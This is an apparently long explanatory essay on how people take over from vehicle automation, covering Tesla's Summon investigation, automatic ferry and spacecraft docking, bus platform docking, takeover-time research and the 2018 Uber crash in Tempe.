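Remote parking can also leave the driver with no easy way to take over. In ADAC's 2021 test, the driver could steer a BMW into a very narrow garage by remote control, but if the car ended up badly positioned, the collision warning came on and the car could not get out again. The driver may then have no room to open a door, get in and drive it out. Before sending the car into a very tight space, the driver therefore has to judge whether it can come back out.

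### Tesla's Actually Smart Summon

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon lets a user call a car across a car park with a phone app. The app shows live pictures from the car's cameras, and the car stops if the user lets go of a button on the screen. Tesla classes the feature as SAE level 2, so the person holding the phone counts as the driver.

On January 6, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 2,585,000 cars (NHTSA, 2025). It knew of 16 crashes at that point, 4 involving Actually Smart Summon and 12 an earlier version, Smart Summon. In several, users said they had too little time to react, whether they were watching the car directly or released the button when they saw the danger. NHTSA also planned to examine whether delays in the phone connection made the car take longer to stop.

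Such delays could matter even at very low speed. A car reversing at 1 mph towards a bollard half a metre away hits it in about 1.1 seconds. A half-second delay in getting the picture to the phone, or the stop command to the car, would use up nearly half of that time.

NHTSA (2026) had counted 159 incidents, excluding duplicate reports, when it closed the investigation on April 3, 2026. It classed 97 of these as crashes, and none caused an injury. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) gives "about 100 crashes", which is evidently the 97 rounded up.

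Tesla's own records supplied 142 of the 159 known incidents. Before the investigation, Tesla had not reported any Summon crashes under the federal crash-reporting order, but that order covers publicly accessible roads, and Tesla intends Summon for car parks and private property. The regulator therefore knew little about the extent of the problem until it asked Tesla for data.

The cars most often hit parking gates, vehicles parked beside them and short bollards, usually early in the trip. NHTSA found that users in these incidents could not see all the way around the car in the app, so they couldn't always tell that it was about to hit something. They could stop the car by letting go of the button, but this did not help much when they saw no reason to stop.

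In two other crashes, the users did have a reason to stop the car. Snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras, the software did not detect this, and the cars drove into parked vehicles. The app showed the blocked view, but neither user stopped the car. In another incident, the car did not stop for a gate arm across a garage exit, and the user did not stop it either. The user also missed the danger, or perhaps assumed that the car had detected it.

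Tesla sent out six software updates during the investigation. Four of them, all in January 2025, improved the detection of blocked cameras. An update in February 2025 improved the car's response to moving gates, and another in November added further object detection. These detection improvements are sensible fixes for the snow and gate crashes, but none gave users a fuller view or more time to react. Limited view and too little time had been the more common problem. If the car now makes fewer mistakes, users will also have fewer chances to learn when to let go.

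NHTSA closed the case because less than 1 percent of millions of Summon trips had led to an incident, and nearly all the crashes caused only slight damage. The agency added that closing the case did not mean it had found the feature free of safety defects, and that it could act again.

The decision seems reasonable on these figures. Even with only two million trips, 159 incidents would be about one in every 12,600 trips. But the count includes only incidents that somebody reported or Tesla recorded, and an owner who scrapes a bollard on private property may not tell anyone. The figures also don't show how often drivers hit the same bollards when they park by hand.

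## Docking ships, spacecraft and buses in tight spaces

Machines can dock some vehicles without a person taking over. Two uncrewed Soviet spacecraft, Kosmos 186 and Kosmos 188, docked automatically in 1967, and automatic systems now bring some ferries to the quay and some buses to the platform. The machine's precision helps most in the final few metres. People have been more useful in deciding whether to start an approach, calling one off, and flying or steering after a sensor or thruster has failed.

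### What makes docking hard

A docking vehicle has to stop against something or within a few centimetres of it. A car parking in a short space also has little room, but it can stop halfway and stay there. A ship drifts unless something counters the wind, and a spacecraft keeps moving until a thruster slows it.

A heavy vehicle can also do serious damage at walking pace. The energy of a moving object is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. A 2,000-tonne ferry that meets the quay at 0.5 m/s, about 1 mph, carries as much energy as a 1.5-tonne car travelling at 41 mph. At 0.1 m/s, the ferry carries as much energy as the same car at 8 mph. A spacecraft is much lighter than a ferry, but a hard contact could damage a hull that holds in the crew's air.

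Wind pushes hard on a ship's tall side. The force is roughly ½ρ*Aw*², where ρ is the density of air (about 1.2 kg/m³), *A* is the area facing the wind and *w* is the wind speed. If the side of the ferry facing the wind is 80 m long and 10 m high, a wind of 10 m/s (19 knots) pushes on it with about 48,000 newtons, or the weight of nearly 5 tonnes. In ten seconds, that would move the ferry about a metre sideways if nothing opposed it.

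A ship's rudder is little help at low speed. It works by deflecting the water that flows past it, and its force is proportional to the square of the water's speed. At 3 knots the rudder has one sixteenth of the force it has at 12 knots, while the wind pushes as hard as before. The table is based on a rudder that can just balance a 40-knot side wind when the ship is moving at 12 knots.

| Ship's speed | Rudder force compared with 12 knots | Strongest side wind the rudder can balance |
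|---|---|---|
| 12 knots | 100% | 40 knots |
| 6 knots | 25% | 20 knots |
| 3 knots | 6% | 10 knots |
| 1 knot | 0.7% | 3 knots |

A captain can regain some of this force with a short burst of the main propeller, which speeds up the water flowing past the rudder behind it. But the burst also drives the ship forward, towards whatever the captain is trying to avoid.

A spacecraft has no wind to deal with, but its path curves in ways that seem odd to someone used to driving. Objects in lower orbits circle the Earth faster, so a craft orbiting 100 m below a space station gains about 940 m on it each orbit, or 17 cm every second, without firing a thruster. The craft's path relative to the station therefore bends, so a pilot who points at the station and waits will miss it.

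### How a ferry docks itself

Many ships have thrusters, propellers that can push the ship sideways even when it is standing still. A captain with several thrusters has to decide how hard each one should push, and automatic docking mostly consists of making that decision repeatedly.

The method comes from dynamic positioning, which engineers developed in the 1960s to hold drilling ships over one spot in water too deep for anchors. A typical system goes through the same steps about once a second:

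1. It estimates the ship's position from satellite signals and its heading from a compass. Near the berth it may also use lasers or radar to measure the distance to the quay.
2. It compares the estimate with where the ship should be on its planned track, and at what speed.
3. It works out the total push needed forwards and sideways, and the turning effort needed to keep the ship pointing the right way. If it measures the wind, it can start pushing back before the ship has moved.
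4. It divides that push among the thrusters.

As a simple example of the last step, suppose the ferry has one sideways thruster near each end, both a distance *a* from the middle. The wind pushes with force *F* at a point a distance *e* forward of the middle. To stop the ship from drifting or turning, the bow thruster has to supply *F*(1 + *e*/*a*)/2 and the stern thruster *F*(1 − *e*/*a*)/2. With the 48,000-newton wind above, *e* = 5 m and *a* = 35 m, that is about 27,000 newtons at the bow and 21,000 at the stern. If both thrusters pushed equally, the bow would slowly swing downwind. A skilled captain balances the thrusters by feel and has to adjust them with every gust.

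The ferry also has to slow down in time. If it slows at a gentle 0.02 m/s², it needs about 950 m to stop from 12 knots, according to the braking formula for trains, and takes about five minutes.

In the first well-known ferry trials, in 2018, the Finnish company Wärtsilä tested automatic docking on the Folgefonn, an 83 m ferry belonging to the Norwegian operator Norled. According to The Maritime Executive's *Ferry Docks Successfully Using Automated Control System* (2018), the crew switched the system on about 2 km from the berth, while the ferry was moving at normal speed. The system then slowed the ferry, lined it up and brought it in until it was secured. Suction pads on the quay held the ferry in place, so nobody had to handle ropes.

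The tests ran from January to April, and the captain never had to take over. In November, Wärtsilä tested the ferry from dock to dock. Wärtsilä's *Auto docking a giant leap for passenger vessels* describes a controller that was built on the company's dynamic positioning system and regulated the ferry's speed and its position on a preset track. Staff from the Norwegian Maritime Authority, the national regulator, watched for three days, and one told Shippax he was impressed by how stable the system was while still in development.

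These tests show that a machine can dock a ferry, but not how often it would fail in ordinary service. The successes come mainly from the company that sells the system, whose engineers were presumably on hand, and a trial can be postponed for bad weather more easily than a scheduled sailing.

### What the captain still does

The ferries that cross the Oslo Fjord between Moss and Horten use two automated functions in regular service. One drives the ferry across the fjord and the other docks it. Kongsberg Maritime, a Norwegian manufacturer, supplied both to the ferries' operator, Bastø Fosen. One of the ferries, the Bastø Electric, carries up to 200 cars and 600 passengers. Its captain, Svein Erik Waskass, told Kongsberg Maritime that a crossing from Horten to Moss takes three presses on a screen.

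The captain still has to watch for other boats. When the first of these ferries crossed automatically, its equipment could detect an object on a collision course but only sounded an alarm, and the captain had to steer clear, according to Kongsberg Maritime's *First adaptive transit on Bastø Fosen VI*. Contrary to common belief, the automatic system could dock the ferry but needed a person to avoid traffic in the open fjord. The company planned to add an anti-collision system later and keep the crew on the bridge.

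Bastø Fosen also requires its officers to practise docking by hand. According to the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Does not fear for his job after first automatic fjord crossing*, the captain or the mate in charge must do this at least twice in every watch. The automation does most of the other trips, depending on the weather and other conditions. The manual dockings are slightly less precise, but they mean that the officer who may have to dock in a gale has docked by hand within the last few hours.

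A ferry that automates only the crossing signals the captain to take over before it reaches the berth. A Kongsberg Maritime fact sheet describes two features that should make this takeover safer. Motors move the captain's levers to match the thrusters, so the thrust doesn't jump when the captain takes hold. If the captain can't take control, the ferry stops at a safe distance from the terminal and holds its position and heading.

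When a ferry is docked by hand, a lapse by the person steering can cause a collision unless someone else on the bridge notices in time. In July 2022 the Cathlamet, a Washington State ferry, struck a cluster of piles while approaching a terminal in Seattle, causing several million dollars in damage. The NTSB concluded that the master had probably fallen asleep for a few seconds.

Holding position is a less secure fallback for a ferry than stopping is for a train. A stopped train's brakes hold it in place without power, but a ferry waiting off a terminal drifts if it loses its thrusters or a good estimate of its position. Holding position therefore works much better when the captain collapses than when the power fails.

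Japan's Olympia Dream Seto has the most ambitious label of these ships. In December 2025, the 942-ton passenger ferry, which sails from Okayama in western Japan, became the first ship that Japan has certified as autonomous, according to the Japanese shipping company NYK (2026). Baird Maritime's *Autonomous navigation system retrofit completed on Japanese ferry* lists berthing at narrow wharfs and avoiding collisions in crowded waters among the project's aims. In a demonstration that month, the ferry left the pier smoothly, detected a ship ahead and changed its route, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST).

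The project's backers describe the technology as equivalent to level 4, the SAE level at which nobody needs to be ready to take over a car. NYK says they are using the car definition for now because there is no agreed one for ships. Level 4 applies only in particular areas and conditions. The ferry still has a crew, who can switch to manual control if there is danger, according to Nation Thailand, and its operator wants them to get used to the system before making full use of it. Having a crew is consistent with level 4, which permits a person to take over, but a smooth voyage with a crew aboard is weak evidence that the ship could have sailed safely without one.

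The Nippon Foundation (2025), which runs the project, expected commercial service to begin by the end of March 2026. In late April, NYK still described the service as upcoming, so it may have been delayed.

### What the shipping code asks of the person in charge

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on July 1 but is voluntary. The IMO expects a binding version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, 2026). The code applies only to cargo ships, so it does not cover any of the ferries above.

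Under the IMO's MASS Code, every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times. The master may work from shore, but should be on board if anyone else is. According to Leite Neves da Luz's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the code says that those supervising the ship should be able to understand what the system is reporting, check its decisions, and intervene or override it. They should get ample time and enough information to work out what is happening before they take control. The override should be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it overrides.

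That last requirement suits docking because, if a fault in the docking computer is pushing a ship towards the quay, an override that passes through the same computer may not work. The code is also stricter than the practice NHTSA found in self-parking cars, some of which did not respond to the accelerator.

It is harder to give the master ample time to take over near a berth. A ferry 5 m from the quay and moving at 0.5 m/s will touch it in ten seconds, but needs 6 m to stop at the gentle braking rate used earlier. A clearer display cannot give the master more time at that point, so a ship has to offer the takeover further out, as the ferries with only the crossing function do.

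Leite Neves da Luz warns of a "capability gap", in which someone is responsible under the rules but lacks the information, time or means to act. He wants the IMO to use the voluntary years to study attempted overrides and near misses instead of just counting voyages without accidents. This seems sensible, because smooth dockings show little about whether the master could have stopped a bad one.

### Kurs and TORU

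Russian cargo spacecraft normally dock without a pilot. They use Kurs, a radio system that has guided Russian dockings since the 1980s. The approaching craft exchanges signals with antennas on the station. The delay in the reply gives the distance, the shift in its frequency gives the closing speed, and the direction it comes from shows where the station is. The craft's computer then fires the thrusters to follow a planned approach, much as a ferry's computer follows its track.

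The backup is TORU, a remote control that lets a cosmonaut inside the station fly the cargo craft. A camera on the craft sends a picture of the station, and the cosmonaut uses two hand controllers, one to move the craft and the other to turn it. On the International Space Station, the control panel is in the Russian module Zvezda.

In 1994, a cargo craft called Progress M-24 failed to dock automatically with the Russian station Mir, and bumped into it on a second attempt. Three days later, Yuri Malenchenko used TORU to dock the craft by hand from on board Mir.

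### The collision with Mir

On June 25, 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev was using the TORU remote-control system to guide a cargo craft, Progress M-34, back to Mir. He was docking by hand as a test, not because the automatic system, Kurs, had failed. Russia wanted to know whether crews could do this routinely, reportedly because Kurs equipment came from Ukraine and had become expensive.

A similar test in March had failed when the television picture didn't appear, and the craft had flown past the station. Engineers suspected that the Kurs radar had interfered with the picture, so they switched the radar off for the June test. Without it, Tsibliyev had no readings of distance or closing speed. He had to judge both from the size of the station on his screen, where it was hard to make out against the clouds below. His crewmates were supposed to spot the craft through a window and measure its distance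 with a handheld laser, but they couldn't find it until it was very close.

The geometry made his task hard. An object's apparent size is roughly its width divided by its distance, so an approaching object appears to grow very slowly while it is far away. Suppose a craft is closing at 3 m/s, about the speed at which M-34 is thought to have hit.

| Distance | Growth of the image in the next 10 seconds |
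|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 3% |
| 500 m | 6% |
| 200 m | 18% |
| 100 m | 43% |

At 1,000 m, a safer approach at 1 m/s would make the image grow by 1 percent in ten seconds. On a blurry screen, a pilot would struggle to tell that from the 3 percent growth at 3 m/s. If the thrusters can slow the craft by 0.05 m/s each second, which is plausible for a craft of about 7 tonnes, stopping from 3 m/s takes 90 m and one minute. By the time the image is obviously growing too fast, the pilot may have only half a minute left to start braking.

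Tsibliyev braked, but too late. The craft struck a solar panel and then the hull of Spektr, one of Mir's modules, and air began to leak out. The crew cut the cables running through Spektr's hatchway and sealed off the module, which saved the rest of the station but lost the power from Spektr's panels. Nobody was hurt.

The collision is better explained by the design of the test than by people being bad at docking, since Malenchenko had succeeded with the same controls. The test took away the measurements that the automatic system would have used and gave the pilot nothing equally good. A computer with only that television picture would probably have struggled as well, particularly a computer of 1997. The collision is strong evidence against switching from automatic to manual control when the automation is working and the operator has less information than the automatic system.

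### When an antenna or a thruster fails

The most recent manual docking went much better. Progress MS-33, which NASA calls Progress 94, launched on March 22, 2026, with nearly three tons of supplies, but one of its two Kurs antennas failed to unfold. NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026) reports that Sergey Kud-Sverchkov, the station's commander, docked it by TORU two days later, at 9:40 a.m. Eastern time. This was six minutes later than planned.

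The circumstances were very different from those in 1997. The crew knew about the fault soon after launch and had two days to prepare. According to NASA, Kud-Sverchkov and Sergei Mikaev set up TORU and completed training on it before the craft arrived. The craft could still fly most of the approach by itself, so Kud-Sverchkov only had to take over for the last 200 m. *Progress MS-33 Truck Successfully Docked to the ISS Manually* (www1.ru, 2026) gives the distance as about 180 m and reports that the craft stopped there before he took over.

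If the craft stops before the pilot takes over, the pilot relies much less on judging speed by eye. A pilot who starts from rest, 200 m away, knows that the closing speed is zero and builds it up with short pushes. At 0.5 m/s, the craft covers the distance in under seven minutes and can stop within 2.5 m at the braking rate assumed for Mir. Muni trains also stand still during the takeover at West Portal, waiting at the platform while the operator changes modes.

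The docking of Boeing's Starliner in June 2024 was a more difficult case because the fault was in the system that moved the craft. Starliner was carrying astronauts for the first time, taking Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station. During the approach, five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters stopped working. Wilmore took manual control and held the craft near the station while engineers on the ground tried to work out how to proceed.

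A spacecraft has to control six motions: forwards and backwards, left and right, up and down, and rotation about each of those three lines. Each motion needs thrusters that point in suitable directions. If the spacecraft loses too many of the thrusters that push one way, neither a pilot nor a computer can make that motion, though a pilot may find an awkward combination of the remaining thrusters that the software was never written to try. Wilmore later said that Starliner had temporarily lost full control of its six motions, and that he wasn't sure it could safely return to Earth either.

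Mission controllers then asked him to take his hands off the controls while they restarted the thrusters remotely. Once four of the five were working again, Starliner returned to automatic control and docked itself, more than an hour late.

So the crew flew by hand in the middle of the approach, and the software carried out the docking. Wilmore's flying kept the craft under control long enough for other people to fix it, and it is hard to know whether the software would have coped without him. But this isn't evidence that a person is better at the final contact, since the crew gave control back to the software as soon as they could. In August, NASA judged the thrusters too uncertain to risk the astronauts, and Starliner undocked and landed in September with no one on board.

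### Buses at a platform

Bus docking allows the best comparison between human drivers and automation, because the same bus can make the same approach hundreds of times under each. A small gap at the platform lets passengers in wheelchairs roll aboard without a ramp, but a driver who aims for one may hit the platform and bend a wheel.

In Eugene, Oregon, the bus operator fitted one 60-foot articulated bus with automatic steering and ran it with passengers for about ten months between 2013 and 2015. The driver still controlled the accelerator and brake, as in a steering-only parking system. Engineers had set magnets into the lane about a metre apart, and two sensor bars under the bus measured its sideways distance from them. They also turned some magnets upside down to form a simple code that gave the steering system information about the route ahead. The project had planned to test satellite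 steering as well, but the equipment wasn't precise enough (Gregg and Pessaro, 2016, *Vehicle Assist and Automation (VAA) Demonstration Evaluation Report*).

The target was a gap of 4 cm. The Federal Transit Administration's *Vehicle Assist and Automation Demonstration Report* (2017) gives the standard deviation of the errors at the six platforms as between 0.73 and 1.02 cm with automatic steering, and between 4.18 and 7.15 cm when drivers steered. About two thirds of results typically fall within one standard deviation of the average.

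The less the gap between bus and platform varies from one docking to the next, the smaller it can be. If a bus may touch the platform no more than about once in 40 dockings, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the driver or system has to aim for a gap of two standard deviations. That is about 10 cm for a driver with a standard deviation of 5 cm, but only 2 cm for a system with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Stopping further out is therefore sensible for drivers, given their level of precision.

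Automatic steering helped most where the approach was awkward. Before one platform at Agate Station, the bus has to make more than two lane changes within 68 m. The largest deviation Gregg and Pessaro report there is 8.48 cm with manual steering and 1.09 cm with automatic steering. These figures seem to come from charts of monthly standard deviations, so some individual dockings presumably deviated more under both kinds of steering.

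The evaluators couldn't match the results to individual drivers, and the drivers didn't switch the system on consistently, which weakens the comparison. If drivers tended to use the system on easier runs, its advantage would look larger than it was. Still, that would not easily explain a difference of four times or more at every platform.

Drivers liked the automatic docking and wanted it at every station, but several preferred to steer between stations themselves because the automatic steering felt jerky in curves. One said that the docking left more attention for pedestrians, bicycles and cars. Riders gave similar answers.

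The drivers needed to stay ready to take over. During a training run in December 2012, before passengers used the system, the bus hit a bump under automatic steering, jumped the kerb of its lane and entered the oncoming lane. The driver took back the wheel and nobody was hurt. One of the two control computers had failed, and the other did not take over because someone had installed a test version of the software by mistake. The operator suspended the system for six months while engineers fixed it. In passenger service, the system detected faults in the bus's electrical supply and warned the driver, who steered by hand until mechanics replaced a bad alternator and battery.

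A driver could not have corrected a similar fault at the platform. If the front of a bus moving at 5 mph veers 2 degrees towards the platform, it closes a 4 cm gap in half a second. A plastic strip along the platform edge, made for tyres to rub against, protects the bus. At that speed, the designers could limit the damage from contact more than they could with a ferry or a space station.

A newer trial in Sweden found the same pattern. Ekman and Johansson (2025), in *Naturalistic Evaluation of a Narrow Navigation System*, followed five drivers for three and a half months on a 13 km route in Västerås, where an electric Volvo bus could dock itself. Drivers found the automated docking precise and less stressful, and passengers found it more comfortable than manual docking. Leaving the stop went badly because the bus accelerated slowly and hesitantly and had trouble merging into traffic. Drivers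 also wanted smoother handovers, and positioning errors partway through the trial temporarily reduced their trust. Five drivers is a small sample, but the difference is plausible because pulling out into traffic depends on predicting what other drivers will do, and stopping at a fixed edge does not.

### When a takeover helps

A machine with good sensors and thrusters is well suited to holding a vehicle on a line to within a few centimetres against wind or momentum, but people still decide whether to attempt it. Captains decide whether the weather is suitable for automatic docking, and mission controllers decided that Starliner could continue after four thrusters started working again. People base these decisions on factors that the docking system may not measure, such as the forecast, the likely cause of a fault, or the consequences of turning back.

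Aborting an approach is also a job for people, but only while there is room to stop. At 0.5 m/s, the ferry in the earlier example travels 2.5 m while a captain takes five seconds to decide, and then needs 6 m to stop. The captain therefore has to call off the docking about 9 m from the quay, when the approach may still look nearly normal. An automatic system can monitor the same signs and stop sooner, so it makes sense for both the captain and the system to be able to abort.

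Whether a person should fly depends on what has failed. When Kurs lost an antenna in 2026, Kud-Sverchkov could use a camera that didn't depend on it. Switching to a pilot helps less when thrusters fail, because the pilot has to fly the same weakened craft as the computer. In 1997, Tsibliyev took over from a system that could have measured distance and speed, and he steered using a picture that showed neither.

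## How long a person needs to take over, and what keeps them ready

An operator can prevent a collision only if the time left before it is longer than the time they and the vehicle need to respond. This comparison is the time budget. If the vehicle keeps its speed, the time left is the distance to the hazard, *D*, divided by the speed, *v*. In that time the operator must notice the danger, decide what to do and move a hand or foot, and the vehicle must then respond.

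A vehicle braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. Dividing that distance by *v* turns it into a time, so the operator can stop short of the hazard if

*D*/*v* > time to notice + time to decide + time to act + *v*/(2*a*)

The last term is half the vehicle's stopping time, because the vehicle covers half as much ground while braking as it would in the same time at full speed.

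### Three time budgets

A BART train at 80 mph covers about 180 m in 5 seconds. With emergency braking at 1.5 m/s², it needs about another 425 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 12 seconds at full speed. An operator who takes 5 seconds to respond therefore has to start responding when the obstacle is at least 600 m away, and one who takes 2 seconds still needs about 500 m. Faster reactions gain fairly little on a fast train because braking accounts for most of the stopping distance.

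In a car, the driver's delay matters more. Suppose a car is doing 70 mph (31.3 m/s) on a motorway when a stopped vehicle becomes visible 150 m ahead. At that speed, the car would reach it in 4.8 seconds. Braking hard, at 7 m/s², the car needs about 70 m to stop, so the driver has the first 80 m, or about 2.6 seconds, to start braking.

| Delay before the driver brakes | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 s | Car stops 18 m short |
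| 2.5 s | Car stops 2 m short |
| 3 s | Car hits at 31 mph |
| 4 s | Car hits at 56 mph |
| 5 s | Car hits at 70 mph, before the driver brakes |

Swerving can take less time than stopping. A car accelerating sideways at 3 m/s² moves 2 m in about 1.2 seconds, which would give the driver an extra second. But the next lane has to be empty, and a driver who has just looked up may not know whether it is.

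A car parking at 0.5 m/s, about 1 mph, with 0.3 m to spare reaches the obstacle in 0.6 seconds. Its brakes need less than a tenth of a second, but most people would need longer than the remaining half-second to realise that the car isn't going to stop and to press the pedal. Low speed doesn't give the driver more time if the clearance shrinks with it. The parking car is moving at about a sixtieth of the motorway car's speed, but its clearance is a five-hundredth as large, so its driver has an eighth of the time.

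Low speed reduces the damage. A car at 70 mph carries about 3,900 times as much energy as it does at 0.5 m/s, so a driver who reacts too late while parking usually dents a bumper. Even a slow car, though, can injure someone it traps against a wall. The driver can also gain time by keeping a foot over the brake or, if the system allows it, by slowing the car. At 0.2 m/s, the car takes 1.5 seconds to cover the same 0.3 m.

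### Why watching makes people slower

The time to notice varies most, and it tends to be longer for someone who is only watching. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control rooms of industrial plants, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates whatever is easy to automate and leaves the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

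Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argues that after a long period of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Something is also usually wrong when the operator takes over, which makes the task harder than normal.

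The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in a few seconds acts on much less information.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so she thought automatic systems should fail obviously.

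The half-hour limit probably matters less for a BART operator than in a quiet control room, because doors and platforms interrupt the monotony every few minutes. The account fits better between stations, where the track is almost always clear and an operator can watch it for years without seeing a person on it. Bainbridge also worried that later operators would never acquire the manual skills that the first people to supervise automation relied on, and BART now hires operators with no experience of trains.

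#### Testing the explanation

Researchers call the state Bainbridge described "out of the loop." *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested it with a navigation task. People made decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and then the system failed. The researchers varied how much of the decision-making was left to each person.

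People with a poorer grasp of what was going on and what would happen next, known as situation awareness, took longer to decide after the failure. Those who kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they went from actively working on the problem to passively receiving an answer.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) then combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a correlation between the degree of automation and each result. The correlation is +1 if a result always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

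| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload people report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and hurt when it failed. This trade-off was much sharper in experiments comparing automation that only supplies information with automation that also chooses or carries out the action, where the correlations were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The second figure comes from very few experiments, but it matters here because automatic train operation (ATO) and self-parking both choose and carry out actions.

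The individual experiments had quite different results. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people worked through several automation failures in a simulation. Their situation awareness tended to rise with more automation, and their recovery from the failures was almost unrelated to it. Most of the 18 experiments used students doing a task they had just learned.

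Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and would rather build design principles from evidence from realistic settings. This objection is serious for a power station or perhaps a ship's bridge, but it seems weaker for a train, where the operator's emergency task is often just to see something on the track and brake.

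*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that researchers tend to treat variation in how people perform as a problem to control, even though few of their own remedies would work without it. Wilmore's flying of Starliner after its thrusters failed may be a good example of useful variation. Variation in response times is harder to defend, since the slowest response may be the one that causes a crash.

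### How long drivers take

Takeover time usually runs from an alert, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Most of the research is on cars.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people to drive in a simulator and to hand over or take back control when the car prompted them. They sometimes watched the road and sometimes read a newspaper, and they faced no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Reading made their responses slower and more variable. At 70 mph, the speed in the simulator, a car covers 59 m in 1.9 seconds and 804 m in 25.7 seconds.

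*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a much larger review, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the motorway example, a driver who braked after 2.72 seconds would hit the stopped vehicle at about 19 mph.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which is the best evidence on what makes takeovers slower or faster.

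| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| An alert instead of no alert | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| A sound instead of a purely visual alert | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect.

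Drivers are slower to take over when they have more time, which Zhang and colleagues explain by distinguishing what drivers can do from what they have reason to do. A driver who isn't in a hurry may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. The 25.7 seconds a driver took in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment therefore doesn't show that the driver would need that long in an emergency. But short times measured in emergencies are a poor guide to how much notice to give drivers in ordinary driving. Eriksson warned that giving drivers only about seven seconds before a routine takeover might make them swerve or brake harshly.

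#### Why the average is a poor guide

A car that gives drivers the average takeover time will give many of them too little. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the 2019 review used averages, so individual drivers could have been much slower, and that collisions involve the unusually slow drivers. The review also measured how soon drivers acted, which is weak evidence of whether they did the right thing.

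*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes an experiment in which young drivers with nothing else to do needed 3.52 seconds on average to take over in dense traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. With that spread, roughly one in six would take longer than 4.7 seconds. A motorway driver who took that long would be braking just as the car reached the stopped vehicle.

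Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on how much time a car should give a driver to take over. They found that outcomes improve as the time budget rises above what the driver needs, then get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who gets an alert long before there is anything to see may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long each driver will need in each situation and add a margin. That seems sensible in principle, but a car that mistakes a drowsy driver for an attentive one would give them too little time.

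The car also can't give the driver more time than its sensors allow. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews that put the minimum for a fully distracted driver at 7 seconds and an adequate time at 10 seconds. At 70 mph, the car would have to detect the problem 219 m ahead to give 7 seconds, or 313 m ahead to give 10. This is easy for the end of a mapped motorway section, whose location is known in advance, but much harder for an unlit vehicle in the lane.

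Nearly all this evidence comes from simulators, and only 5 of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, in which drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to take over. If they were mostly test drivers, whose job was to watch the road, ordinary drivers would probably take longer.

Train operators may respond differently. They don't steer, so they have less to decide, but hazards are rarer and may take longer to notice. At Walnut Creek, the student reacted too late to save the two workers.

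### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own experimental driving system. One operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, less than the half-hour in Bainbridge's account.

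The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash gives the sequence. The car was travelling at about 44 mph.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The system changes its classification several times and doesn't correctly predict her path |
| 1.2 s | The system recognises a collision course but holds off braking for one second |
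| 0.2 s | The system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had repeatedly looked down during the trip. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked after the impact.

To stop from 44 mph by braking hard, at 7 m/s², the car had to start braking about 1.4 seconds before it would otherwise have reached Herzberg. If an attentive operator needed another 1.5 seconds to respond, the operator had to notice Herzberg about 2.9 seconds before the car would have reached her. In the dark, a person may not have seen Herzberg as early as the radar detected her, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

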